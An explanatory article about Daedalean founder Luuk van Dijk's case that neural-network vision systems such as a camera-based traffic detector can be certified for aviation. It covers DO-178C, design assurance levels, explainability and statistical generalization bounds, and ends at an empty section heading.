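# Luuk van Dijk's argument that neural networks can be certified for safety-critical flight

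## Who Luuk van Dijk is and how aircraft software is approved

Luuk van Dijk is a software engineer with a doctorate in physics who founded the Swiss avionics company Daedalean in 2016. Since then he has argued that aviation authorities can approve neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples, for tasks in which an error could kill people. Authorities normally accept aircraft software if its developer built it under DO-178C, a standard that ties code to written requirements and tests. Van Dijk holds that the learned part of a neural network does not fit this scheme, since no programmer wrote its behaviour down. He also thinks that "explainable AI", methods that show people why a network gave a particular output, will not make it fit. He would rely on statistical evidence that the network works on new data, backed by controlled data and a documented training process.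 Aviation Today (2020) reported that he called worry about "non-determinism" a red herring, because the finished system is reproducible. In his view, the developer's real task is to show that the laboratory data represent the randomness of the world outside.

In an interview with Head (2019), published as *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot*, van Dijk said that existing safety processes should work mostly unmodified. He expected to need a new means of compliance (a method that an authority accepts for showing that a design meets a safety rule) only for the requirements on the subsystem that contains the network. He said that people who must trust their lives to a system "have a right to demand proof", and he did not ask for leniency. His emphasis has since shifted somewhat. In 2019 he told Head that Daedalean had tools to look inside its networks and so predict how they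 would behave in critical situations. In Daedalean's *Explainable AI* (2022), the company answered "We think not" when asking whether explainable AI could bring networks under DO-178C.

### From Google to Daedalean

Before Daedalean, van Dijk held senior software engineering posts at Google in Zurich and at SpaceX, where his projects included flight software and machine learning, according to Revolution.Aero's *Luuk van Dijk*. His co-founder, Anna Chernova, is a mathematical biologist and licensed helicopter pilot who had worked at Google as a quantitative analyst, according to Avionics News' *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Avionics* (2023). The two took the list of tasks a candidate must perform for a commercial helicopter licence and set out to build systems that outperform people at each one. By their count, 30 to 40 percent of the tasks involve the pilot's eyes, and they began with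 computer vision.

In 2024 Daedalean announced that Bas Gouverneur, previously chief technology officer of the Swiss aviation firm RUAG, would replace van Dijk as chief executive that October. Van Dijk was to stay on as executive chairman and lead relations with regulators, including the FAA and EASA, the aviation safety authorities of the United States and the European Union, as eVTOL Insights' *Daedalean Announces Bas Gouverneur as New CEO* reported. The defence company Destinus then bought Daedalean in a deal announced in August 2025 and completed in January 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International. When Destinus (2026) announced the completion, it put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes and said that work on civil aviation would continue. It announced no post for van Dijk, whose last announced role is executive chairman.

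### A camera system that looks for other aircraft

Daedalean's first product, PilotEye, uses cameras to find other aircraft and warn the pilot about them. Existing collision-avoidance systems rely on the other aircraft carrying compatible equipment, so they can miss a glider or drone that has none. Van Dijk told TechRadar that the camera system can recognise a Cessna three nautical miles away, "when it's just a dot in the sky", and that it never gets tired or distracted. He conceded that it works well only in good visual conditions.

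*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean co-written by van Dijk, describes a system of this kind in detail. In the version it analyses, a camera on the nose takes 12-megapixel pictures. Ordinary software masks out any part of the aircraft itself, adjusts the image channels to a standard range and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The neural network processes each tile and outputs boxes around suspected aircraft, each with a category, such as fixed-wing or rotorcraft, and a confidence value between 0 and 1.

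A tracking program, also ordinary software, joins boxes from successive pictures into tracks. It treats a new detection as tentative until further detections confirm it, deletes tracks that lose their detections, and can fill a short gap by extrapolating the movement. The pilot's display then shows where the other aircraft is. The network itself processes only one image at a time. Cima and colleagues deliberately confine machine learning to this small part of the system because it makes the safety analysis easier.

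They consider two uses. In one, the system advises a pilot, who still looks out of the window. In the other, it feeds a flight computer that steers the aircraft with no pilot involved. Both are for daytime flight in good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground.

### How a hazard sets the level of rigour

An applicant for approval begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers grade the effect of each function of the aircraft and its systems failing or giving misleading information. A *minor* failure slightly increases the crew's workload. A *major* one increases it significantly or may injure passengers. A *hazardous* one could seriously or fatally injure someone aboard, and a *catastrophic* one causes multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

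For the traffic system, the grade depends heavily on whether the crew knows about the failure. If the system stops and alerts the crew, Cima and colleagues rate the failure as minor, because the pilot looks out for traffic unaided. If it stops silently while another aircraft is on a collision course, they rate the failure as hazardous. Their ratings for the advisory system assume that pilots do not become less watchful because the system is there. Without a pilot, the same silent failure becomes catastrophic.

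The grade determines how rarely the failure may occur and the software's design assurance level (DAL), which sets how much evidence the software needs. DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. For small aeroplanes, the FAA's *AC 23 1309 1E*, *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), provides a more lenient scale. It is guidance, not regulation, so applicants may propose another method. Class I typically covers aeroplanes with a single piston engine weighing up to 6,000 pounds, Class II covers twin-engine and turbine aeroplanes up to the same weight, Class III covers heavier ones, and Class IV covers commuter aeroplanes. The table gives the maximum average probability of failure per flight hour, with the usual DAL for a primary system.

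| Failure | Class I | Class II | Class III | Class IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻³, D |
| Major | 10⁻⁴, C | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁵, C |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁶, C | 10⁻⁷, C | 10⁻⁷, B |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁶, C | 10⁻⁷, C | 10⁻⁸, B | 10⁻⁹, A |

These numbers come from accident history and some judgment. Light single-engine aeroplanes had suffered about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of those. That gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ fatal accidents per flight hour for all system failures together. The FAA assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁶ for each.

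The required level therefore depends on the aircraft as well as the function. Cima and colleagues used Class IV as their example of a small aeroplane, though they also allowed for helicopters and electric air taxis, which have their own rules. In Class IV, a primary system whose failure would be hazardous requires level B. In the lighter classes it requires level C, the level to which Daedalean was developing PilotEye, according to the company's *Behind the Scenes*. In an older roadmap, Daedalean expected direct control of an aircraft in an emergency landing to require level B.

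### From requirement to tested code

Once the level is known, DO-178C governs the software's development. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published it jointly, and its European designation is ED-12C. Holloway writes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that compliance with its predecessor was the primary route to approval for software on commercial aeroplanes for about two decades. Authorities accept compliance with DO-178C, but the law does not require it, and van Dijk's proposal for a different kind of evidence depends on the law allowing other routes.

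Developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into source code. A compiler then translates the source code into instructions that the aircraft's computer executes. At each step, developers document the links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the test that checks it. This traceability works in both directions, so a reviewer can start from any line of code and find the requirement it implements.

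A simplified example is the traffic system's rule for alerts near the ground, where parked and taxiing aircraft would set off needless ones. The high-level requirement is that the system should give no alerts below 300 feet. A low-level requirement might be to switch the alerts off if the height reading is valid and below 300 feet. The programmer writes this as a single "if" statement with two conditions, and the testers feed in various heights and check the result.

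Passing these tests is not enough, because the program may still contain code that no test has run. Structural coverage analysis measures which parts of the code ran during the tests derived from the requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that code that did not run can reveal a gap in the tests or the requirements, or a function that nobody intended.

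How far a developer must go depends on the level:

- **Level D** requires high-level requirements and tests against them. The objectives for low-level requirements and source code do not apply, as Dmitriev and colleagues point out.
- **Level C** adds those objectives, together with statement coverage: every statement must run at least once. In the example, one test with a valid reading of 250 feet is enough.
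- **Level B** adds decision coverage, so that every decision comes out both ways. The example now needs a second test in which the alerts stay on.
- **Level A** adds modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The example needs three tests: a valid low reading, a valid high reading and an invalid low one.

With this method, developers don't have to test every combination of conditions. Six conditions can combine in 64 ways, but seven tests can be enough, as shown in a worked example by LDRA, a maker of testing tools. At level A, developers must also examine the compiler's output, because compilers can add code that has no counterpart in the source.

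None of this yields a failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often a cable or a sensor breaks, but a programming error is present from the first flight and causes a failure only when certain conditions trigger it. For software, authorities use the DAL instead of a failure rate. Van Dijk stressed this in 2020, saying that nothing in the DO-178C process guarantees that a system will fail no more than once in 10⁷ hours, the FAA's ceiling for a hazardous failure in Classes III and IV. He has a point, since authorities already accept software without a measured failure rate, but that leaves open whether a measured error rate for a neural network would be good enough.

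### What a neural network is and how it learns

A neural network is a calculation in many layers. A tile from the traffic camera enters as 786,432 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative sum with zero. Its output goes to units in the next layer, which do the same with their own weights. Daedalean uses convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights across the whole image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The last layer gives the boxes, categories and confidence values.

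Programmers choose how the layers are arranged, but training sets the millions of weights. As van Dijk explained to TechRadar, people first mark the aircraft in a large collection of images. A training program then runs the network on these images, compares the network's answers with the human ones, and "fiddles with the parameters" until the two reliably agree. Avionics News reported that by early 2023 Daedalean had gathered 1.2 million images from 500 hours of flight video, including 7,000 staged encounters between two aircraft.

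The fiddling follows a rule. Let *L* be a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. For each weight *w*, the program calculates ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the error would change if that weight alone increased slightly. In the simplest version it then replaces *w* with

*w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* is a small positive step size. If raising the weight would increase the error, the program lowers it, and the other way round. It repeats this for all the weights, over many rounds of images.

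The developers then test the network on annotated images not used in training, and later in flight, and use the mistakes they find to improve the next version. When they are satisfied, they freeze the weights. Van Dijk told Head that he ruled out a network that keeps learning in flight, "because then I have no idea how to prove anything about ...". The network installed in the aircraft is therefore a fixed calculation that always gives the same output for the same input.

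## Why he says DO-178C does not fit a neural network and explainable AI will not help

Van Dijk's case against applying DO-178C to the learned part of a system has four premises. He and his company put them forward at different times, in interviews, in reports written with EASA and in a video:

1. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, and the usual measure of test coverage reveals almost nothing about a network.
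2. Non-determinism is the wrong worry, because a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. The uncertainty lies in what the camera will see.
3. DO-178C does not guarantee a failure rate for ordinary software either.
4. Explaining a network's outputs would not restore the missing traceability.

Even researchers who propose a different solution accept his point about traceability. His point about explanations is easier to dispute, because it assumes engineers use machine learning only where they cannot write rules.

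### 1. Weights have no requirements behind them

Under DO-178C, a reviewer can pick a number in the source code and find out why it is there. The 300 in the traffic system's alert rule, for example, comes from the 300 feet in the requirement. A network's weights instead have the values that helped reduce the total error over the training images, and changing one slightly can alter the response to many different images. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match the weights to particular functions of the network.

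The difficulty starts before training. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) points out that engineers typically cannot turn the requirements for such tasks into low-level ones. For example, they can write "detect other aircraft" but not the rule for when a few grey pixels in front of a cloud count as a Cessna.

Coverage fails for a different reason. The code for a network's units is a loop that multiplies and adds, with hardly any decisions, so the same statements run whether the picture shows an aircraft or an empty sky. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly picked input achieved 100 percent code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the same point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

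One possible way to fit a neural network into DO-178C is to treat its weights as data. The standard allows for "parameter data items", such as configuration tables, which change what a program does without changing its code. But the developer must then verify all the behaviour that results from the table, and Dmitriev and colleagues think this is impossible for a large network. They prefer to treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirement. It specifies every multiplication, so a programmer can trace each line of code to it, but nobody can trace the network itself to the high-level requirement to detect aircraft.

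Researchers have also proposed new coverage measures, such as the share of a network's units that the tests activate. When Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed these proposals, nobody had worked out how much of this coverage to require at each design assurance level. Van Dijk's premise therefore stands, except that developers can still trace training images and test results to requirements, and his own proposal depends on their doing so.

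### 2. A frozen network is reproducible

Van Dijk calls non-determinism a red herring because it comes from the network's surroundings rather than the network itself. Training starts from random weights, and a second run may produce a different network. But chance plays no further part once the developers have frozen the weights, and the authority would approve only that frozen version.

In a 2020 webinar that Aviation Today covered, he said that avionics makers keep uncertainty out of their systems and leave the pilot to cope with it. The pilot deals with haze, glare and aircraft half hidden by a hill, and avionics developers have not had to write requirements for them. A camera system that looks for traffic takes over part of that job, whether it uses a neural network or a handwritten program.

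Developers usually train a network on one kind of computer and convert it to run on another. They may also remove some weights or store them with fewer digits, so the network that flies is not quite the one they trained. Cima and colleagues think the two probably can't be made exactly equal, so they propose measuring the errors again on the version that will fly. This solves the problem, though it may be slow because the aircraft's computer is not built to process large datasets.

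Reproducibility also proves less than it seems to, because a camera in flight practically never takes the same picture twice. An authority needs to know that similar pictures give similar outputs. The alert rule changes its output at one known height, but a network may have many such edges in unknown places, where slightly different light turns a detection into a miss. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants evidence that a network withstands small changes to its input, and the FAA lists sensitivity to such changes among the properties it wants applicants to address. A deterministic network can still do badly on both, so van Dijk's answer has to come from his evidence about new data.

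### 3. DO-178C does not guarantee a failure rate

Van Dijk made his remark about one failure in 10⁷ hours in the same webinar. (Aviation Today printed "107 hours", without the superscript.) He added that software is "already an exception, compared to all the other systems in your aircraft".

Networks do not automatically deserve the same exception. Instead of a failure rate, authorities have a documented reason for every piece of handwritten code at the higher levels. Van Dijk's own first premise is that a network's weights lack such reasons.

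The errors differ too, because a handwritten program with no mistakes does what its requirements specify every time, while a network built without mistakes will still miss some aircraft. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes an experimental runway-sign detector that has to find more than 95 percent of signs, so it can miss almost one in twenty and still comply. The authority needs an error rate for a component like this, and van Dijk agrees, since his whole proposal is to provide one. His premise helps him only against people who think DO-178C already provides one.

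### 4. Explanations would not restore traceability

The source for the last premise is Daedalean's eight-minute video *Explainable AI: Beware What You Wish For*. In the synopsis, Daedalean rejects explainable AI as a way to apply DO-178C. It proposes instead to demonstrate generalization, meaning performance on new data, and to measure how far laboratory data differ from what the aircraft encounters. No speaker is named in the synopsis, so the argument is the company's, and attributing it to van Dijk is an inference from his position as chief executive. Daedalean does not explain its reasoning there either, so the account below is a reconstruction built around a chapter title, "Traceability: Beware of what you wish for".

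An explanation of one output, such as which pixels mattered most when the network reported a helicopter, covers only one picture. A low-level requirement has to cover every picture the system may receive, which no number of individual explanations can do. If the explanations were so complete that engineers could tell from them what the network would do with any picture, the engineers would have a set of rules. A programmer could write those rules as ordinary code, trace and test them under DO-178C, and leave the network out of the aircraft. On this argument, full traceability is possible only for tasks that never needed machine learning.

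Cima and colleagues, including van Dijk, similarly assume that models simple enough for people to read would not perform well enough for the applications they have in mind, so they leave those models aside.

That assumption does not hold everywhere. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. An algorithm already did this, and engineers replaced it because the network needs much less computation. Learning can also produce readable rules that nobody knew beforehand. Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University has trained models that consist of a manageable number of if-then statements. The argument is sound only where neither an existing algorithm nor a short list of learned rules does the job well enough. Finding distant aircraft in camera pictures is very probably such a task.

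Existing explanation methods also fall well short of the complete explanations that the argument imagines. One of them, LIME, replaces the network *f* near a particular picture *x*₀ with a simpler model *g*, chosen to make

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

as small as possible. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the network on variations of the picture, π gives more weight to variations close to *x*₀, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. In practice the program divides the picture into patches, greys out different combinations of them, runs the network on each version and works out which patches mattered. In a well-known demonstration, this exposed a classifier that had called a husky a wolf because of the snow behind it. But the simple model holds only near that one picture. Cima and colleagues note that a model which imitates the network everywhere may be impossible to keep simple.

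Cima and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove an output. In one test they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and in another they trained networks on shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Two popular methods passed these tests, but another, guided backpropagation, failed. A convincing map may therefore create unwarranted confidence. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) gives the same warning about AI in general and adds that explanations may cause harm.

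Explainable AI has a further weakness when applied to a traffic detector. Most methods explain why the network detected something, but the more dangerous error is missing an aircraft on a collision course. Cima and colleagues suggest that a miss may be harder to explain than a detection.

This argument is somewhat at odds with van Dijk's 2019 remark to Head that tools for looking inside the networks allowed "predictable and testable statements". Head presented Daedalean as a company that had chosen a more explainable kind of network as its way to certification. The two positions are strictly compatible, because engineers can learn something useful by inspecting a network even if the inspection does not satisfy DO-178C, and they must still test any testable statement. But the 2019 claim went further than the evidence in the later report, and van Dijk seems to have kept the tools while expecting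 less of them. In that report, Cima and colleagues treat pictures of a network's inner workings as sanity checks, which may reveal a fault but cannot establish that the network works.

### How much of DO-178C he would keep

In *Airworthy AI; challenges of certification*, Van Dijk (2018) called for new ways to prove to authorities that deep neural networks are airworthy. A year later he said that only the requirements for the subsystem containing the network needed new means of compliance, and told Head that Daedalean was still examining that assumption. His claim is therefore narrower than "DO-178C does not work for AI". In PilotEye, Daedalean applies DO-178C to the conventional software around the network, and established hardware and system standards to the rest.

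The exception is narrow, but it covers the component that finds the aircraft. Daedalean also writes that going from level C to level A adds verification steps but leaves the implementation steps the same. That is plausible for handwritten code, but the extra steps include stricter forms of code coverage, which by van Dijk's first premise would reveal almost nothing about the network.

### Meeting DO-178C with a network anyway

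Dmitriev and colleagues accept that networks break traceability and coverage, but deny that this always prevents compliance. Their test case is the runway-sign detector, in three versions. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot and needs level D. The second, which they put at level C, warns the pilot and brakes the aircraft if the pilot does not react. The third guides an aircraft that taxis by itself and needs level B or A.

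For level D, they trained the neural network YOLOv2 to draw boxes around signs in 128-by-128-pixel images. They used 500 images from a flight simulator, keeping 30 percent of them for testing, and about 50 frames from online videos of real airports. A detection counted as correct if the network gave the right type of sign and its box overlapped the true one by more than half. Precision exceeded 99 percent on the simulated and real test images combined, but they give no separate figure for the real ones.

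The argument for compliance is that the written requirements and the training images serve as high-level requirements, which people can review, and the network serves as the low-level requirement, for which level D has no objectives. The gap in traceability remains, but level D does not require closing it. The approach also assumes that the network does not learn in flight. The researchers tested the network only on an ordinary PC because they expected conventional methods to cover its installation on aircraft hardware.

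At level C, the missing objectives apply. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues therefore added a second network of a different design, Faster R-CNN. A different person developed it in a different programming language, using images from a different simulator. A monitor compares the two networks' outputs and blocks them if the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if the overlap of their boxes, divided by the total area the boxes cover, is below 0.32. The researchers chose that threshold to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time. They argue that because the networks check each other, each can be built to level D while the system as a whole reaches level C.

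Of the 23 additional objectives they analysed, the researchers report meeting 14 directly and four by testing the network model instead of the final code. They use the two-network design to justify the other five, which include traceability of low-level requirements and statement coverage. Van Dijk's objection still applies because the design compensates for the missing evidence without producing it.

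The compensation is enough only if the networks make different mistakes. Using separate simulators helps, but both sets of images follow the same written data requirements. These list distances of 10 to 16 metres, although the system was originally required to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. Both networks may therefore have the same gaps, and a monitor that detects disagreement cannot catch a sign that both miss. Blocking the output is reasonable only while a pilot is there to take over.

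The step down to level D may also meet resistance in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a learned component a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system, and that EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B. Dmitriev and colleagues left their self-taxiing version, better robustness tests and ways to detect unfamiliar inputs to future work. So neither their approach nor van Dijk's has an accepted route to certification above level C.

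### The explanations EASA still wants

EASA's position is closer to van Dijk's than it may appear. Its 2024 guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, requires explainability in addition to learning assurance, the planned and documented activities that give confidence in a learned component. Developers and certifiers need enough technical explanation to justify the network's behaviour, pilots need explanations that help them use its output, and investigators need recorded data. Where the network cannot be fully understood, EASA expects additional safety measures.

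Van Dijk's objection does not apply to using explanations during development. One of Daedalean's networks mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images had included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a part shaped much like a cone. Explanation methods can help engineers spot this kind of confusion and correct the training data without claiming that the weights are traceable.

For pilots, whose needs are simpler, Cima and colleagues propose showing an enlarged picture of the detected aircraft and marking whether each position on the display was detected or extrapolated. The pilot can then check an alert at a glance without knowing anything about the network, but there is no picture to check when the system misses an aircraft.

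The determinism van Dijk describes helps accident investigators. If the aircraft recorded the camera images, investigators can rerun the same frozen network on them and reproduce the error. They can then use the developers' methods to look for its cause, with the same risk of being misled.

The objection does apply to certifiers who expect explanations to replace the link from requirement to code. The FAA's 2024 roadmap seems to lean toward this. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize it as requiring applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee them. Van Dijk can agree if "traceable" means that tests tie the network's outputs to written requirements, but no large network will pass if it means giving a reason for each weight.

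Cima and colleagues offer certifiers a different kind of explanation, arguing that the data, the documented training process and the mathematics of generalization together explain the system as a whole to readers who know the subject. They call this stronger than any comparable explanation of complex human decisions. It explains why the network should seldom be wrong, but it would not explain why the network missed a particular aircraft.

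## Whether statistics can guarantee that a network works on new data

Van Dijk argues that if the test data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, the network will perform in flight as it did in testing, within a stated margin. The statistics behind this are standard. It is harder to say whether the data can be representative enough and the margin small enough for aviation.

### True error and measured error

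Take a frozen network and score each picture 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The *true error*, *E*, is the average score over all the pictures the aircraft could meet, with likelier pictures counting for more. Nobody can calculate it, because there is no end to such pictures. The *measured error*, *Ê*, is the average over *n* test pictures, and the *generalization gap* is the difference between the two. A generalization bound limits this gap:

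P(*E* − *Ê* < ε) > 1 − δ.

Here ε is the margin, and δ is the risk that the developers happened to draw an unusually easy set of test pictures.

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, including van Dijk, use bounds of this form in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), which describes a Daedalean camera system that guides small aircraft towards a runway. They restate the two kinds of bound from the first EASA-Daedalean report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). One kind needs only the finished network's test results on fresh data. The other uses the training results and a measure of the network's complexity, and usually needs no fresh data.

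A test-based bound holds only if the test pictures are drawn independently from the same mix of pictures that the aircraft will encounter, have correct labels or very nearly so, and played no part in building the network. When EASA announced the 2020 report, it noted that the work relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case, and that the results still had to be generalized.

### One network, a hundred networks, every network

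For a single frozen network, the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|*Ê* − *E*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

To measure the error to within 0.01 with 99.9 percent confidence, the developers need ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 38,000, test pictures. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a large network needs no more test pictures than a small one.

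The developers have to count the right pictures. Most pictures of the sky contain no aircraft, and a broken detector that never reported anything would get all of those right. To put an upper limit on the rate of missed aircraft, the developers need 38,000 pictures with aircraft in them. A separate figure for hazy days requires another 38,000 taken in haze.

They may also want to test several networks and keep the best, which makes it more likely that a good result is due to luck. For 100 candidates fixed in advance, they replace 2/δ with 200/δ, and the number of pictures they need rises to about 61,000, which is still feasible. But if they study the aircraft the network missed and retrain it to catch them, those pictures become training data and the bound no longer applies. Cima and colleagues admit that the 2020 report was somewhat misleading about this, and say that developers must carefully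 control any repeated use of the test set.

The second kind of bound carries the same reasoning much further. It has to hold for whichever network the training happens to produce, so it must cover all the networks that training could have produced. With one million weights of 8 bits each, there are 256^1,000,000 of them. The logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million, so with a million pictures the margin is

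ε ≈ √(5,500,000 / 2,000,000) ≈ 1.7.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this margin is useless. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 28 billion pictures.

Researchers have found better bounds by using the fact that trained networks are simpler than their number of weights suggests, but these bounds were still weak for deep networks. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5 percent for a network whose measured accuracy was 65 percent. In EASA's *MLEAP* study, which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis completed in 2024, the bounds tested on aviation tasks were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. According to the study, some measures based on the size of the weights get worse as generalization improves.

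This criticism does little to weaken van Dijk's argument. He and his co-authors themselves call the classical complexity bounds vacuous, and they take their numbers from test data. They would use the bounds only to check whether a network is too complex for its data. But a good test result doesn't show why the network works, so nobody can infer from it how the network will perform in conditions the test left out.

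### From errors per picture to failures per hour

An error rate known to within one percentage point is far too imprecise for aviation. Daedalean's landing system processes six pictures a second, or 21,600 in an hour of flight. If the network got one in 10,000 wrong, it would make about two errors an hour. The limit for a hazardous failure in a small aeroplane is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per hour.

An alternative is to fly the whole system and count failures. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so *T* must be at least ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flying. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million hours. With one failure,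 the first figure rises to about 474,000 hours. Strictly speaking, the test must be repeated for each new version of the network.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that such software meets its required failure rate. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. By their analysis, if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for 500 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of getting through the next 500.

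Both papers apply equally to handwritten programs and neural networks, though neither is about neural networks or van Dijk. They support his point that DO-178C does not guarantee a failure rate, but they rule out a crude version of his proposal, in which Daedalean simply flies the finished system until the statistics are good enough.

The task is more manageable if developers count encounters instead of hours. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours. If the traffic system misses one such encounter in 1,000, it fails once in 10 million hours, which meets the 10⁻⁷ target. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Daedalean staged 7,000 encounters, more than that minimum, but any it used for training would not count. Staged encounters must also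 be as difficult as real ones, and pilots have good reasons to avoid staging the most dangerous ones.

### What the rest of the system can contribute

A network is only one part of the system, and other parts can catch its errors. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative hazard analysis for an aircraft that lands by camera. Some functions are allowed to fail only once in a billion approaches, but runway detection is allowed to fail once in 10,000 because conventional software monitors the network's output. About 30,000 approaches without a failure would demonstrate that the network meets the runway detection limit.

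Tracking over several frames can help too. If a network misses an aircraft in 5 percent of frames and the misses are independent, it misses the aircraft in ten frames in a row with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, but if the misses always coincide, the probability is still 5 percent. The actual probability lies between these two figures, and testing single frames cannot show where.

Balduzzi and colleagues work out a similar case for their runway detector. They assume that the network has a 10 percent chance of missing the runway in each frame of a five-minute track, independently of the other frames. A tracker that stops after five misses in a row has a 1.6 percent chance of losing the runway. If the limit is ten misses, the chance falls to about one in six million, but the aircraft relies on an extrapolated position for longer.

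Their own measurements cast doubt on this independence, because the network's errors in reading the runway's geometry stayed correlated for about three seconds. At six frames a second, ten frames take less than two seconds. If misses last as long as those errors did, ten frames contain little more information than one. In the flight tests, the false detections were real objects that the network mistook for runways, and a tracker will follow such objects as well as it follows a real runway. The report says that a complete assessment would have to account for the correlation.

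Correlation is less of a problem for the test set. A million pictures taken at six a second cover 46 hours of flight, and 20 professional annotators would need roughly six weeks to label them. Counting only one picture every three seconds leaves about 55,000, still more than the 38,000 in the first example. But pictures from one flight also share weather and dirt on the lens, so 46 hours over many days and places are far more useful than 46 hours over one airfield in a single month.

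A second sensor can offer stronger protection. If a camera and a radar each miss one aircraft in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they will both miss only one in a million. Glare does not affect radar, which is a physical reason to expect the two to fail in different situations. Butler and Finelli's objection also applies here, because engineers cannot confirm by testing that two parts fail independently at such low rates. They have to argue for independence from how the parts work, which is easier for a camera and a radar than for two networks trained on similar pictures.

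### When the test data do not match the flight

All these calculations assume that the test pictures come from the same mix as the pictures in flight. In a webinar covered by Aviation Today, van Dijk accepted that developers must show this.

The domain gap, the difference between the two sets of pictures, adds a term to the bound. Suppose that a share *d* of the pictures in flight is of a kind missing from the test set, such as low sun over snow. In the worst case the network gets all of them wrong. Then, with the same confidence as before,

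*E* in flight ≤ *Ê* + ε + *d*.

Adding test pictures of the old kind reduces ε but does not change *d*. If *d* is 3 percent, the error in flight may be three percentage points higher than the error measured in the test, even with a billion test pictures.

Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and found that Daedalean had landing data in about 700 of them. The empty boxes were mostly approaches that are dangerous to fly, such as steep ones well off to the side. The data also included no runways wider than 50 metres and no desert backgrounds, and the researchers wanted more pictures in poor weather. They concluded that the data were not complete enough, which they had expected from a project of this size. Even if every box were filled, the data would also have to match how often each situation occurs.

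When they calculated error margins as an illustration, they left out one runway because the network's errors there were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. They also optimistically assumed that a million test pictures would give the same results as their smaller validation set. The resulting margins are narrow, but they do not apply to landings on the excluded runway. The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and the measured errors departed from it mainly at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are.

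There is also no standard way to prove that data are representative. The EASA study identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and tested a range of methods on tabular, image and speech data. None of the methods could isolate even some of the factors. The results were "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis, although the study described the methods as useful for organizing an assessment. Engineers can therefore offer evidence for van Dijk's central condition but cannot yet demonstrate it quantitatively.

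Simulation can supply situations that are too dangerous to fly. Durand and colleagues build on a method that searches a simulator for conditions in which the network is likely to fail, then weights the failures by how often those conditions are expected to occur. This estimates the failure probability with far fewer runs than random sampling. But the estimate depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones, so Durand and colleagues would check the simulator against flight tests.

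### A network that admits it does not know

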